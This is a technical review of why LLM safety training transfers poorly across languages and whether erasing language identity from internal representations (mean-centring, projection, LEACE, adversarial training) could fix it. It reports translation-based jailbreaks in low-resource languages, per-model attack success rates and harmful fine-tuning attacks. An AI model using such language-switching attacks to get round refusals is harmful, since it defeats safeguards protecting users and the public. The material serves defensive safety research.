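# Removing Language Identity from Language Models to Make Safety Training Carry Over Between Languages

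## Why refusals weaken outside English, and the proposal to erase language identity

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant. Part of this training, known as safety training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb or defrauding pensioners. Most of the safety training examples are in English and a few other major languages. The assistant answers in dozens of languages, but in many of them it declines harmful requests less reliably than in English. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety learned in English "does not transfer reliably to other languages". They attribute this to causes including thin coverage of smaller languages in the text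 that models first learn from, a shortage of native-language data on which answers people prefer, and internal representations of safety that carry over badly between languages.

One proposed remedy is to remove the information in a model's internal representations that reveals which language a text is in (its language identity). Researchers call this removal erasure. The proposal treats the language of a prompt as a nuisance attribute, meaning a property of the input that should not affect the decision. For example, whether a model should explain how to poison a water supply does not depend on whether the question is in English or Zulu. After erasure, the argument goes, a refusal learned in English can no longer depend on anything specific to English, so it should apply in every language.

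### How safety training produces a refusal

A model trained only to continue text has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers create one by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair each harmful prompt with a written refusal and adjust the parameters to make that refusal more probable. In preference tuning, they supply a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and raise the probability of the better one relative to the other. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first fits a separate scoring model to human judgements, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

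Models learn when to refuse through training rather than from a written rule. Training changes the parameters until something in the model's internal state, when it reads a harmful prompt, leads it to refuse. If every harmful example is in English, "this request is harmful" and "this request is harmful and in English" fit the examples equally well. The training data don't favor the broader pattern, and this ambiguity is the basis for the proposal to erase language identity.

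Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Suppose a token enters a layer with vector *x*. The layer's attention component brings in information from other tokens by adding a vector *a*. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token separately, taking *x* + *a* as input and adding a further vector *m*. Leaving aside some rescaling, the next layer receives *x* + *a* + *m*. The model's internal state is this running total, called the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, what an early layer adds stays available to later ones unless one of them cancels it.

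A linear probe tests what information a given layer's residual stream contains. To build one for harmfulness, researchers record the layer's vectors for many harmful and harmless prompts, often at the last token of the prompt. They then fit a weighted sum of the vector's entries that is high for the harmful prompts and low for the harmless ones. If the sum also separates prompts that were not used in the fitting, the layer holds information about harm in an easily readable form. A probe for language works in the same way, and erasure usually aims to make every linear probe for language fail. The model may not use the information that a probe finds.

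### How researchers score refusals

Testing requires harmful prompts, the model's answers to them, and a judge, which is nearly always another model. The most common source of prompts in this field is MultiJail (Deng et al., 2024), which has 315 harmful requests in ten languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Javanese. PolyRefuse (Wang et al., 2025) contains prompts translated into 14 languages and is used mainly to study the internal directions behind refusal.

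Researchers usually focus on the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it declines, often measured with XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. A model that declines everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so a higher refusal rate means little without the over-refusal rate.

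A lower refusal rate does not necessarily mean a higher attack success rate. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 291 MultiJail requests. It refused 71.1% of them in English and 50.9% in Swahili, yet the automatic judge flagged similar shares of the answers as harmful, 6.9% in English and 6.2% in Swahili. An answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless to a criminal because it is vague or because the model misread the question. The judge may also have missed harmful answers in Swahili, where its agreement with human labels fell below the team's 80% threshold.

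How a study counts successful attacks matters at least as much. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, count any coherent answer that is not a refusal as a success. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, have a judge sort answers into safe, unsafe and invalid, and report only the unsafe share. Both teams gave Qwen2.5-7B Swahili translations of requests from AdvBench. The success rate was 96% under the looser rule and 36% under the stricter one. Differences in translation and prompt selection may explain part of this, but the counting rule probably explains most of it. Figures from different studies for the gap between English and other languages therefore can't be compared without checking what each study counted.

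### How large the gap is

According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Yong and colleagues found in 2023 that harmful prompts in low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for prompts in high-resource languages. Deng and colleagues estimated that the risk of harmful content was about three times as high in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

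Atil and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in ten languages, using 200 plainly worded requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers in seven of the languages.

| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
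| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 16.0 | 15.5 | 26.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 8.5 | 19.0 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5 | 4.0 | 13.5 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |

The gap between English and other languages is wide in the four open models and almost absent in the two closed commercial ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, it already appears in Turkish, a widely spoken language. Size alone does not close the gap, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave unsafe answers to half of the Telugu requests.

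The open models do worse still in lower-resource languages. Ifebi and colleagues sorted 18 languages into four tiers by available training data and counted how often models failed to refuse plainly translated requests. The failure rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 8% in the top tier to over 70% in the lower two, and reached 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use, averaged about 35% in the lowest tier. The earlier reservation about what such failures contain also applies here.

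There is less evidence for the newest commercial models. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release of its Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that 94.67% of the bare model's answers to harmful prompts did not facilitate the harm. This harmless response rate was 99.53% on the consumer website, where standing instructions accompany every conversation. Over-refusal was 0% and 0.34%, respectively. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports a harmless response rate slightly below that of its predecessor, Opus 5, with over-refusal again rare.

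The Fable figures pool seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian). If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts, a pooled failure rate of 5.33% could mean 5.33% in every language, or 37% in one and none in the other six. The even spread is more likely, since a third-party summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, mentions "minimal differences" across the same seven languages under the heading *Section 8*. But Hindi, the least well-resourced of the seven in the grouping that Ifebi and colleagues use, is in the third tier of four, so these figures are not evidence about Yoruba or Zulu.

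In very small models the gap can reverse, with more harmful compliance in English than in other languages. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, measured how often models comply with the 440 harmful prompts of SORRY-Bench. Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2% in English, 17.7% in Portuguese and 16.6% in Hindi. The researchers suspect that output quality is part of the reason. A model that can barely write Hindi can't give much help with a harmful request. The danger arises when a model writes a language well enough to help but refuses too rarely.

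### How much safety carries over without erasure

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 show almost no gap between languages. This may be because ordinary safety training carries over well when the model is good enough, or only because the developers trained on many languages. Experiments with a known training language are more informative.

A well-known early success concerned toxicity, meaning hateful or abusive text, rather than refusals. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) applied DPO to several multilingual models using 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, all in English. They then gave each model toxic openings in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. For mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama3-8B, where the team trained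 only a small set of added parameters, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The training also reduced fluency somewhat and, in the larger models, variety.

Li and colleagues also found out why it worked. An MLP consists of many units called neurons. Each has a key vector, the pattern that switches it on, and a value vector, which it adds to the residual stream when it is on. Some value vectors promoted toxic words in several languages, and the matching keys responded to toxic prompts in several languages. Training in English made these neurons less active, and toxicity fell in the languages where they had been active. It tended to fall more in languages where the model was better at matching sentences with their English translations, and it fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

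Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work in which refusals of malicious instructions transferred poorly between languages. A plausible reason for the difference is that generating toxic words relies on these shared neurons whatever the language of the prompt, whereas refusing first requires recognising what the user wants.

Refusals do carry over between languages to some extent, but unevenly. Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese using SafeGrad, a method that adjusts each training step so that it conflicts less with a set of stored refusals. The set had only 47 refusals, none in Swahili. After training, the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts was 5.8 points higher than the original model's in English and 4.6 points higher in Swahili. The team detected no gain in Korean or Chinese, although both had examples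 in the set.

Harmful fine-tuning carries over between languages more readily than safety training does. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, showed that fine-tuning on harmful material in one language weakens a model's safety in all the languages they tested. For each language, they also identified the 20% of the model's parameters that mattered most to safety. In Qwen-2-7B, the English and Chinese sets overlapped by 69.7%, compared with 20% expected by chance, and the overlap with parameters important for harmless instructions was substantially smaller. Much of the mechanism that produces refusals therefore seems to be shared between languages, so damaging it would weaken refusals in all of them, but some languages may still fail to trigger it even when it is intact.

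Harmless fine-tuning has less uniform effects. Hawkins and colleagues translated 1,000 innocuous examples into eight languages and fine-tuned six small models from three families separately on the English original and each translation. They then tested each fine-tuned model in English and in the language it was fine-tuned on. Gemma-3-1B's compliance with harmful English prompts rose from 30.2% to 65.5% after fine-tuning in English, to 72.0% after Portuguese and to 76.8% after Hindi. The larger Gemma-3-4B hardly changed when fine-tuned in English, but after fine-tuning in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before. Qwen3-0.6B complied less after fine-tuning, perhaps because its general quality was collapsing.

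They also measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In five of the six models, fine-tuning in English shifted this direction the most, yet the English-tuned versions often behaved most like the original model. This would be expected if the models' safety depended partly on language. However, all the models had four billion parameters or fewer, and the Irish training data contained many translation errors.

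Nikkumbh and colleagues found the same unevenness in a single model. When they fine-tuned Tiny Aya on the harmless instructions without the stored refusals, the share of flagged Korean answers to harmful prompts rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, with no detectable change in English. Leaving the Korean examples out of the training made no detectable difference. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who did not know which answers came from which model, confirmed a rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the automatic judge had measured. Other results in this field that rest on an automatic judge alone may also be overstated.

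### The proposal as four claims

Safety training in its ordinary form thus carries over partly and unpredictably. The argument that erasing language identity would make it carry over reliably needs four things to be true:

1. The model understands the harmful request in the weaker language.
2. Safety training ties refusal to features of the training languages.
3. Removing language identity forces refusal onto features that the languages share.
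4. The model can still answer in the user's language afterwards.

Probes offer a rough test of how well a model understands that a prompt is harmful. Ifebi and colleagues trained probes for harmfulness at every layer of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the upper three tiers of languages, the probes scored 0.85 or more from the early layers onward, even for languages in which the models often failed to refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, the scores fell towards 0.5 in the late layers. Erasing language identity can at best remove an obstacle between recognising harm and refusing, so it can do little where the model hardly recognises the harm.

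The most contested of the four claims is that refusal depends on features of the training languages. The uneven effects of harmless fine-tuning support it, but the overlap of safety-related parameters is evidence against a strong version of it. Ifebi and colleagues instead favour the view that all languages share one refusal mechanism, but a harmful prompt in a weaker language produces too faint a signal along the direction that triggers it. If they are right, language identity may not be why refusals weaken. Removing it would leave the signal just as faint, and it would be better to strengthen the signal or lower the threshold.

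The argument that erasing language identity makes safety training rely on shared features assumes that a model represents language and meaning separately enough to erase language without losing meaning. Where the two overlap, erasure also removes some meaning and makes the model less capable. Erasure also doesn't force training to rely on harmfulness, since training may rely on some other regularity in the examples, such as their topics or blunt phrasing. And most erasure methods guarantee only that a linear classifier can no longer detect the language, so the model, which is nonlinear, may still be able to.

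Treating language as a nuisance attribute is a problem when the model has to answer in the user's language. The language of a request shouldn't affect whether the model helps, but it has to affect which words the model produces, and both depend on the same residual stream. A model that has lost track of the language may correctly refuse a harmful Swahili request but do so in English, or answer a harmless one in a language the user cannot read. Ordinary fine-tuning can already disturb the choice of output language. Hawkins and colleagues noticed that a few of their models' answers to English prompts were in the language used for fine-tuning.

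How much the proposal relies on each claim depends on when language identity is erased. A developer can erase it before safety training by altering the model or its representations once and then training as usual, but later layers or the training itself may rebuild what was removed. Erasure during safety training applies the operation at every step, so that refusals form without access to the erased information. This version fits the argument best, because the argument is about which features training ties refusals to, but it also has the greatest need for a way to restore the language for the answer. Erasure at use leaves the parameters alone and edits the residual stream while a finished model reads a prompt. It takes little compute and is easy to undo, but the refusals have already formed. If they depend on features of English, erasure at use may remove part of what triggers them and make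 the model less safe in English without making it any safer in Zulu.

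## How language identity is erased, and what erasure cannot guarantee

Researchers erase language identity mainly by mean-centring, subspace projection, linear erasers fitted to language labels, or adversarial training. The first three apply linear operations to residual stream vectors and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Adversarial training changes the parameters so that the model stops producing vectors that differ by language. Every method needs a sample of prompts labelled by language, and the choice of sample matters at least as much as the method.

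### Subtracting each language's mean

Mean-centring subtracts from each vector the average vector of its language. Let *x* be the vector for a prompt at some layer, *m*ₗ the average over sample prompts in its language, and *m* the average over the whole sample. The new vector is

*x′* = *x* − *m*ₗ + *m*

After mean-centring, all languages have the same average. The difference between any two prompts in the same language does not change, so whatever separated harmful from harmless English prompts still separates them. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, credit the method to work by Libovický and colleagues on multilingual encoders in 2020, and mention a later variant that also equalises the variances. Mean-centring subtracts a different vector for each language, so the language of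 each prompt must be known. A prompt that mixes Swahili and English has no obvious mean to subtract.

### Projecting out the span of the means

Subspace projection applies one operation to every prompt, whatever its language. It has four steps:

1. Compute the mean vector of each of the *K* languages and subtract the overall mean *m* from each.
2. Place the results side by side as the columns of a matrix *M*.
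3. Compute the singular value decomposition *M* = *USV*ᵀ. The columns of *U* are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the language means differ along them.
4. Keep the first *r* columns, *U*ᵣ, and remove each vector's component along them.

The new vector is

*x′* = *x* − *U*ᵣ*U*ᵣᵀ(*x* − *m*)

Here *U*ᵣᵀ(*x* − *m*) measures how far the vector lies from the overall mean along each chosen direction, and *U*ᵣ turns those distances back into a vector to subtract. The centred means of *K* languages span at most *K* − 1 dimensions, so *r* = *K* − 1 is enough to make all the means equal. A smaller *r* removes the largest differences and leaves the rest.

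Projection is cruder than mean-centring because it removes all variation along the chosen directions, including variation between prompts in the same language, some of which may reflect meaning.

With two languages, the only direction to remove is the difference between their mean representations. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this kind of single projection on gender in word vectors. It hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method described next, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

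### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, find the directions by training classifiers. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), begins with a linear classifier for the attribute, which scores a vector by its product with a weight vector *w*. The projection

*P* = *I* − *ww*ᵀ / (*w*ᵀ*w*)

where *I* is the identity matrix, removes each vector's component along *w*. Every projected vector then gets a score of zero from that classifier, which is what it means to lie in the classifier's nullspace. Other directions may still reveal the attribute, so INLP trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats until no new classifier beats guessing the most common label. Each round costs at least one dimension.

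Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of erasure to remove gender from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

### Linear guardedness and LEACE

These linear methods aim for a representation that *linearly guards* language, meaning that no linear classifier reading it can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, including the logistic loss used to train most probes. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that this holds exactly when all languages have the same mean vector, or equivalently, when no entry of the representation has any covariance with the language labels. Mean-centring and subspace projection with *r* = *K* − 1 both meet this condition on the sample used to fit them.

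Many linear operations make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least on average, measured by squared distance, among those that do not need to be told each prompt's language. Its formula is

*x′* = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *m*)

The terms act from right to left:

- (*x* − *m*) centres the vector on the overall mean.
- *W*, the inverse square root of the vectors' covariance matrix, rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction and their entries are uncorrelated. This is known as whitening.
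- *P* keeps only the part of the whitened vector that lies in directions that covary with the language labels. There are at most *K* − 1 of these.
- *W*⁺, the pseudoinverse of *W*, undoes the rescaling.

The product is the part of the vector that a linear classifier could use to tell languages apart, and the formula subtracts it. Whitening matters because, as Yamamoto and colleagues note, vectors inside language models tend to vary far more in some directions than in others. The formula needs only means and covariances, so it doesn't require training a classifier.

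The post *oracle leace*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes a version that does use each prompt's label. For language labels, this version is the same as mean-centring.

### Reversing the gradient of a language classifier

Adversarial training builds the erasure into the model. *Adversarial Deep Averaging Networks for Cross-Lingual Sentiment Classification* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2016) used it to transfer a sentiment classifier from English to Chinese and Arabic. The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns a text into a vector. A task classifier predicts a label from that vector. In the paper, the label was the sentiment of a review; for refusals, it would be whether a request is harmful. A language classifier predicts the text's language from the same vector.

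The language classifier trains in the ordinary way, to lower its own loss. Let *g* be the gradient of the task loss with respect to the extractor's parameters θ, and *q* the gradient of the language classifier's loss with respect to the same parameters. With step size η, the extractor's update is

θ ← θ − η(*g* − λ*q*)

Ordinary training would add *q*, making the language easier to identify from the vector. The minus sign instead moves the extractor towards vectors that reveal less about the language. In practice, a special layer passes the vector forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The constant λ sets the weight given to hiding the language relative to the task.

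Texts in the second language need only a language label, so for safety training, nobody would have to write refusals in Zulu. In Chen and colleagues' final version, adding the language classifier to the network raised accuracy on Chinese reviews from 29.1% to 42.5%.

The extractor learned faster than the language classifier, so Chen and colleagues passed the reversed gradient to the extractor only once in several batches. Their final version replaces the classifier with a score that estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one language's vectors would have to move to match the other's. This version trained more steadily.

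Another problem, described in *Learning an Artificial Language for Knowledge-Sharing in Multilingual Translation* (Liu and Niehues, 2022), is that the extractor receives almost no gradient when the language classifier is accurate, even though the extractor's vectors then hold the most information about language. If the classifier gives the correct language a probability *p*, the gradient at its raw score has size 1 − *p*, which is 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Liu and Niehues replaced the usual loss, −log *p*, with log(1 − *p*) when updating the extractor. The gradient then has size *p*, or 0.99 in the same case.

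Adversarial training can in principle remove traces that linear methods miss, but it does not guarantee their removal. Ravfogel and colleagues point to earlier work in which an attribute seemed hidden from the classifier used in training, but new classifiers of the same design could often still recover it.

### A worked example: when harm and language are correlated

Suppose a model's vectors have only two entries. The first is +1 for English and −1 for another language, and the second is +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. Language and harm then lie on separate axes, which is the most favorable case for erasure.

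Suppose a developer fits an eraser on a sample that is half English, in which 80% of the English prompts but only 20% of the others are harmful. Combining an English safety dataset with ordinary text in the other language could easily produce such a sample. The mean of the English vectors is (1, 0.6) and that of the others is (−1, −0.6). The difference is (2, 1.2), so the direction that separates the language means points partly along the harm axis.

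Projecting out that direction removes 1.2² / (2² + 1.2²), or about 26%, of the squared length of the harm axis. In this example, mean-centring and LEACE both reduce the language entry to zero and change the harm entry to harm − 0.6 × language. Harmful and harmless prompts in the same language stay 2 apart, but the two languages shift relative to each other. The table shows where each group ends up on the remaining axis.

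| Group | Share of sample | Original position | After mean-centring or LEACE | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmless | 10% | (1, −1) | −1.6 | −1.37 |
| Other, harmless | 40% | (−1, −1) | −0.4 | −0.34 |
| English, harmful | 40% | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| Other, harmful | 10% | (−1, 1) | 1.6 | 1.37 |

Suppose the model then learns to refuse from English examples alone, with its threshold halfway between the two English groups. On the original vectors, the threshold would be 0 on the harm axis and would perfectly separate harmful from harmless prompts in the other language. After mean-centring, the threshold is −0.6. Harmless prompts in the other language lie at −0.4, above the threshold, so the model refuses all of them. If the shares are swapped, so that 20% of the English prompts and 80% of the others are harmful, the threshold is 0.6 and harmful prompts in the other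 language lie at 0.4, so the model answers all of them. In both cases, mean-centring causes errors that would not occur with the original vectors.

If the same share of prompts is harmful in both languages, the two languages' means differ by (2, 0). All three methods then remove the language axis and leave the harm axis intact.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved a general version of this result. Whenever the attribute and the task label are correlated, a representation that linearly guards the attribute must either lose the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute linearly readable among examples with the same task label. If harmful and harmless prompts are equally far apart in both languages, the shift between languages within each class equals that distance times the difference between the languages' shares of harmful prompts. In the example, this is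 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2, the gap in the table between −1.6 and −0.4 and between 0.4 and 1.6.

Erasers should be fitted on parallel translations (the same prompts in every language), so that every language has the same share of harmful prompts and the same mix of topics. Differences in either can distort an eraser. Yamamoto and colleagues fitted LEACE on 2,560 parallel sentences in each of 12 languages. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove language and source from document embeddings. They warn that the projection also alters content that depends on the erased attribute.

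Without translations, a developer can weight the examples so that each language has the same share of harmful ones, an approach that *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proposes for the analogous problem in fairness research. Alternatively, the developer can fit the eraser within each class, as Ravfogel and colleagues did in some experiments by training each round's classifier on examples from a single task class. A closed-form version of LEACE by He and colleagues removes only the directions along which the attribute varies within a class. In the worked example, it puts all harmful prompts at (0.6, 1) and all harmless ones at (−0.6, −1), whatever their language, so a threshold set on English works for both languages. In tests on chest X-rays, this version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under ordinary LEACE.

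Even with parallel translations, mean-centring can increase refusals in a language where language identity never blocked them. Suppose that harmless prompts sit at 0 on the harm axis in both English and Zulu, while harmful ones reach 1 in English but only 0.4 in Zulu, as expected if weaker languages produce a fainter signal of harm. If half the prompts are harmful, the means are 0.5 in English and 0.2 in Zulu. An English threshold at 0.5 misses the harmful Zulu prompts. After mean-centring, both languages share the same mean and their harmful prompts lie above it, so a threshold at that mean catches them all. Refusals in Zulu rise because mean-centring has in effect lowered the Zulu threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. A rise in refusals after mean-centring is therefore weak evidence that refusal depended on language identity.

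### What a nonlinear reader can still recover

In the table, the groups alternate between English and the other language along the remaining axis. The language means are equal, so a logistic classifier fitted to these positions cannot achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. But each of the four positions belongs to a single language, so a rule with several thresholds identifies the language every time, and a small neural network can learn such a rule. Guardedness limits a classifier's loss, which is not quite the same as its accuracy, so even a single threshold can beat chance. Here, labelling everything above 1 as the other language and the rest as English is right 60% of the time.

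The same weakness appears in real data. After INLP had reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a neural network with one hidden layer on the same word vectors, and it recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The MLPs in a language model are also nonlinear, so information that a linear probe can't detect may still affect whether the model refuses.

Mean-centring can even add information of this kind. In the worked example, four out of five harmful prompts were English, so a prompt's position on the original harm axis was an imperfect clue to its language. After mean-centring, its position on that axis reveals the language with certainty. EleutherAI warns in its post on the label-based version of LEACE that such an eraser can increase the information nonlinear methods can extract, because it uses the true label. EleutherAI therefore advises against training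 deep networks on the resulting vectors and recommends ordinary LEACE instead. This advice applies directly to plans to mean-centre a model's representations and then run safety training on them. In the worked example, however, ordinary LEACE offers no protection because it produces the same four positions as mean-centring, whereas a balanced sample would protect against the problem.

### Data, languages and layers outside the guarantee

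Linear guardedness holds exactly only for the vectors used to compute the means and covariances. On new prompts, some difference between the language means remains. He et al. show that, when the original difference is strong, the squared size of the remaining difference after whitening grows in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of entries in the vector and *n* is the number of examples used for fitting. For a model with 4,000 entries per vector, *n* would be smaller than *d* even if all 3,150 prompts in MultiJail were used. Fitting an eraser for a large model takes tens of thousands of sentences, many more than most collections of harmful prompts contain.

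Erasure guarantees nothing for languages missing from the sample. Yamamoto and colleagues applied their eraser to six languages they had not used to fit it. In plots of the resulting vectors, sentences in the 12 fitted languages mixed together, but sentences in the other six still clustered somewhat by language. This matters for safety because the languages with the weakest refusals often have the fewest translated sentences.

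Yamamoto and colleagues fitted their eraser on a weighted average of each sentence's token vectors and then applied it to every token. But individual tokens can reveal the language even when these averages do not. The vector for "because", for example, has to differ from the vector for its Swahili equivalent for the model to distinguish the two words.

After erasure at one layer, later layers can also rebuild language identity. If the eraser acts only on the last token of the prompt, the next attention component can copy the language back from earlier tokens. If it acts on every token, the next MLP can turn nonlinear traces of the language into linearly readable ones. Erasing one layer also shifts the vectors that later layers produce, so erasers fitted to those layers in the unmodified model no longer match. *LEACE* avoids this mismatch by fitting erasers in sequence. It erases at the first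 layer, runs the model from there to get new vectors for the second, fits an eraser to those, and repeats this for each later layer. Projection at selected layers lacks this protection, and in one experiment on a model solving problems, a probe could still detect the language after projection. Fine-tuning creates a similar mismatch, because updating parameters below the eraser changes the vectors that reach it.

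### When invariance must raise errors

The formal case for erasure comes from domain adaptation, the study of how a classifier trained on one kind of data performs on another. For refusals, the source domain would be English prompts, the target domain Zulu prompts, and the label whether a prompt is harmful. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that

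target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains + disagreement between their labelling rules

The distance compares how vectors are distributed in the two domains. The disagreement measures how often the correct rule for one domain would give the wrong label in the other. This is the closest thing the proposal has to a supporting theorem. Safety training in English lowers the source error and erasure lowers the distance, so if the labelling rules agree, refusals must carry over.

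However, erasure can make the labelling rules of two domains conflict. Zhao and colleagues construct an example with one-dimensional vectors. Source examples are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. Target examples are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. A classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive makes no mistakes in either domain. Adding 1 to every source example and subtracting 1 from every target example aligns the domains perfectly, with both spread evenly from 0 to 1. But the positive examples are now in the upper half of the source domain and the lower half of the target domain. Any classifier that labels a point correctly in one domain labels it incorrectly in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 1. Mean-centring would align the two domains in the same way.

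In that case half of each domain is positive. When the shares differ, full invariance causes errors however well the labelling rules agree. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the error rates in the two domains. Zhao and colleagues proved that

*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ ½(*D*ₗₐᵦₑₗₛ − *D*ᵥₑ꜀ₜₒᵣₛ)²

whenever the first distance is at least as large as the second. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. One compares the shares of each label in the two domains, and the other compares the vectors. The proof rests on the fact that a classifier sees only the vectors. If the vectors have the same distribution in both domains, so do the classifier's predictions. When the true shares differ, some predictions must be wrong.

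If 80% of prompts are harmful in one language and 20% in the other, the bound under full invariance is about 0.14. Counting errors directly gives a stronger result, because the model must refuse the same share of prompts in both languages. If it refuses half, it is wrong on at least 30% of prompts in each. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) gives the general rule that at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference between the groups' harmful shares.

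Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used gradient reversal to transfer digit recognition between image datasets with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the target dataset rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy on the source dataset kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that when label proportions differ, better alignment means a higher joint error.

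This theorem does not cover linear guardedness, which makes only the languages' means equal. In the table above, the harmful shares are 80% in one language and 20% in the other, yet a threshold at 0 classifies all four groups correctly. This is possible because linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces of language. Adversarial training aims at full invariance, so the theorem applies to it more directly.

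Zhao, Hu and Risteski (2020), in *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation*, extended the argument from labels to whole sentences. Suppose a system translates from two source languages into one target language through a shared representation, and the distributions of that representation for the two source languages differ by at most ε. Then the two translation error rates satisfy

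*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ *T* − ε

where *T* is the total variation distance between the two sets of correct translations, meaning the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of sentences. If one source language supplies mostly news and the other mostly scripture, *T* is large, and a fully invariant system must translate at least one of them badly. Unlimited data and computation would not help.

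The theorem makes no assumptions about how the languages are related. Zhao, Hu and Risteski also prove that if all the documents come from a common encoder–decoder process, a system can learn to translate between every pair of languages from aligned documents for only some of the pairs. The number of pairs needed grows only in proportion to the number of languages.

### Which assumptions hold for refusals

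A developer can avoid unequal shares of harmful prompts across languages by enforcing invariance on a sample of parallel translations. The shares are then equal, and both lower bounds on classification error fall to zero. Real users may still send harmful requests more often in one language than in another, but this is not a problem. An eraser fitted on balanced data maps a request and its translation to similar vectors without forcing the overall distribution of vectors to be the same in each language.

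Even when the shares are equal, the labelling rules may disagree after alignment. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) points out that the 2019 bound is uninformative in this case, and that adversarial training without target labels can still match the wrong classes to each other. For refusals, such a mismatch would put harmful English prompts among harmless Zulu ones. A developer can check for this with parallel translations, since each prompt should land near its own translation.

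It seems unlikely that harmful and harmless would be completely reversed in well-supported languages, because the parameters that matter for safety overlap so much between English and Chinese. In Yoruba and Zulu, where the accuracy of probes for harmfulness falls towards chance in the late layers, the vectors contain little information about what is harmful, and aligning them with English can't add it.

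The translation result applies to the answers in its strongest form. Its proof also works when each source language has its own target language. A correct answer to an English prompt is in English and a correct answer to a Swahili prompt is in Swahili, so the two sets of correct answers never overlap and *T* is 1. The error rates for the two languages must then add up to at least 1 − ε, however well the developer balances the data.

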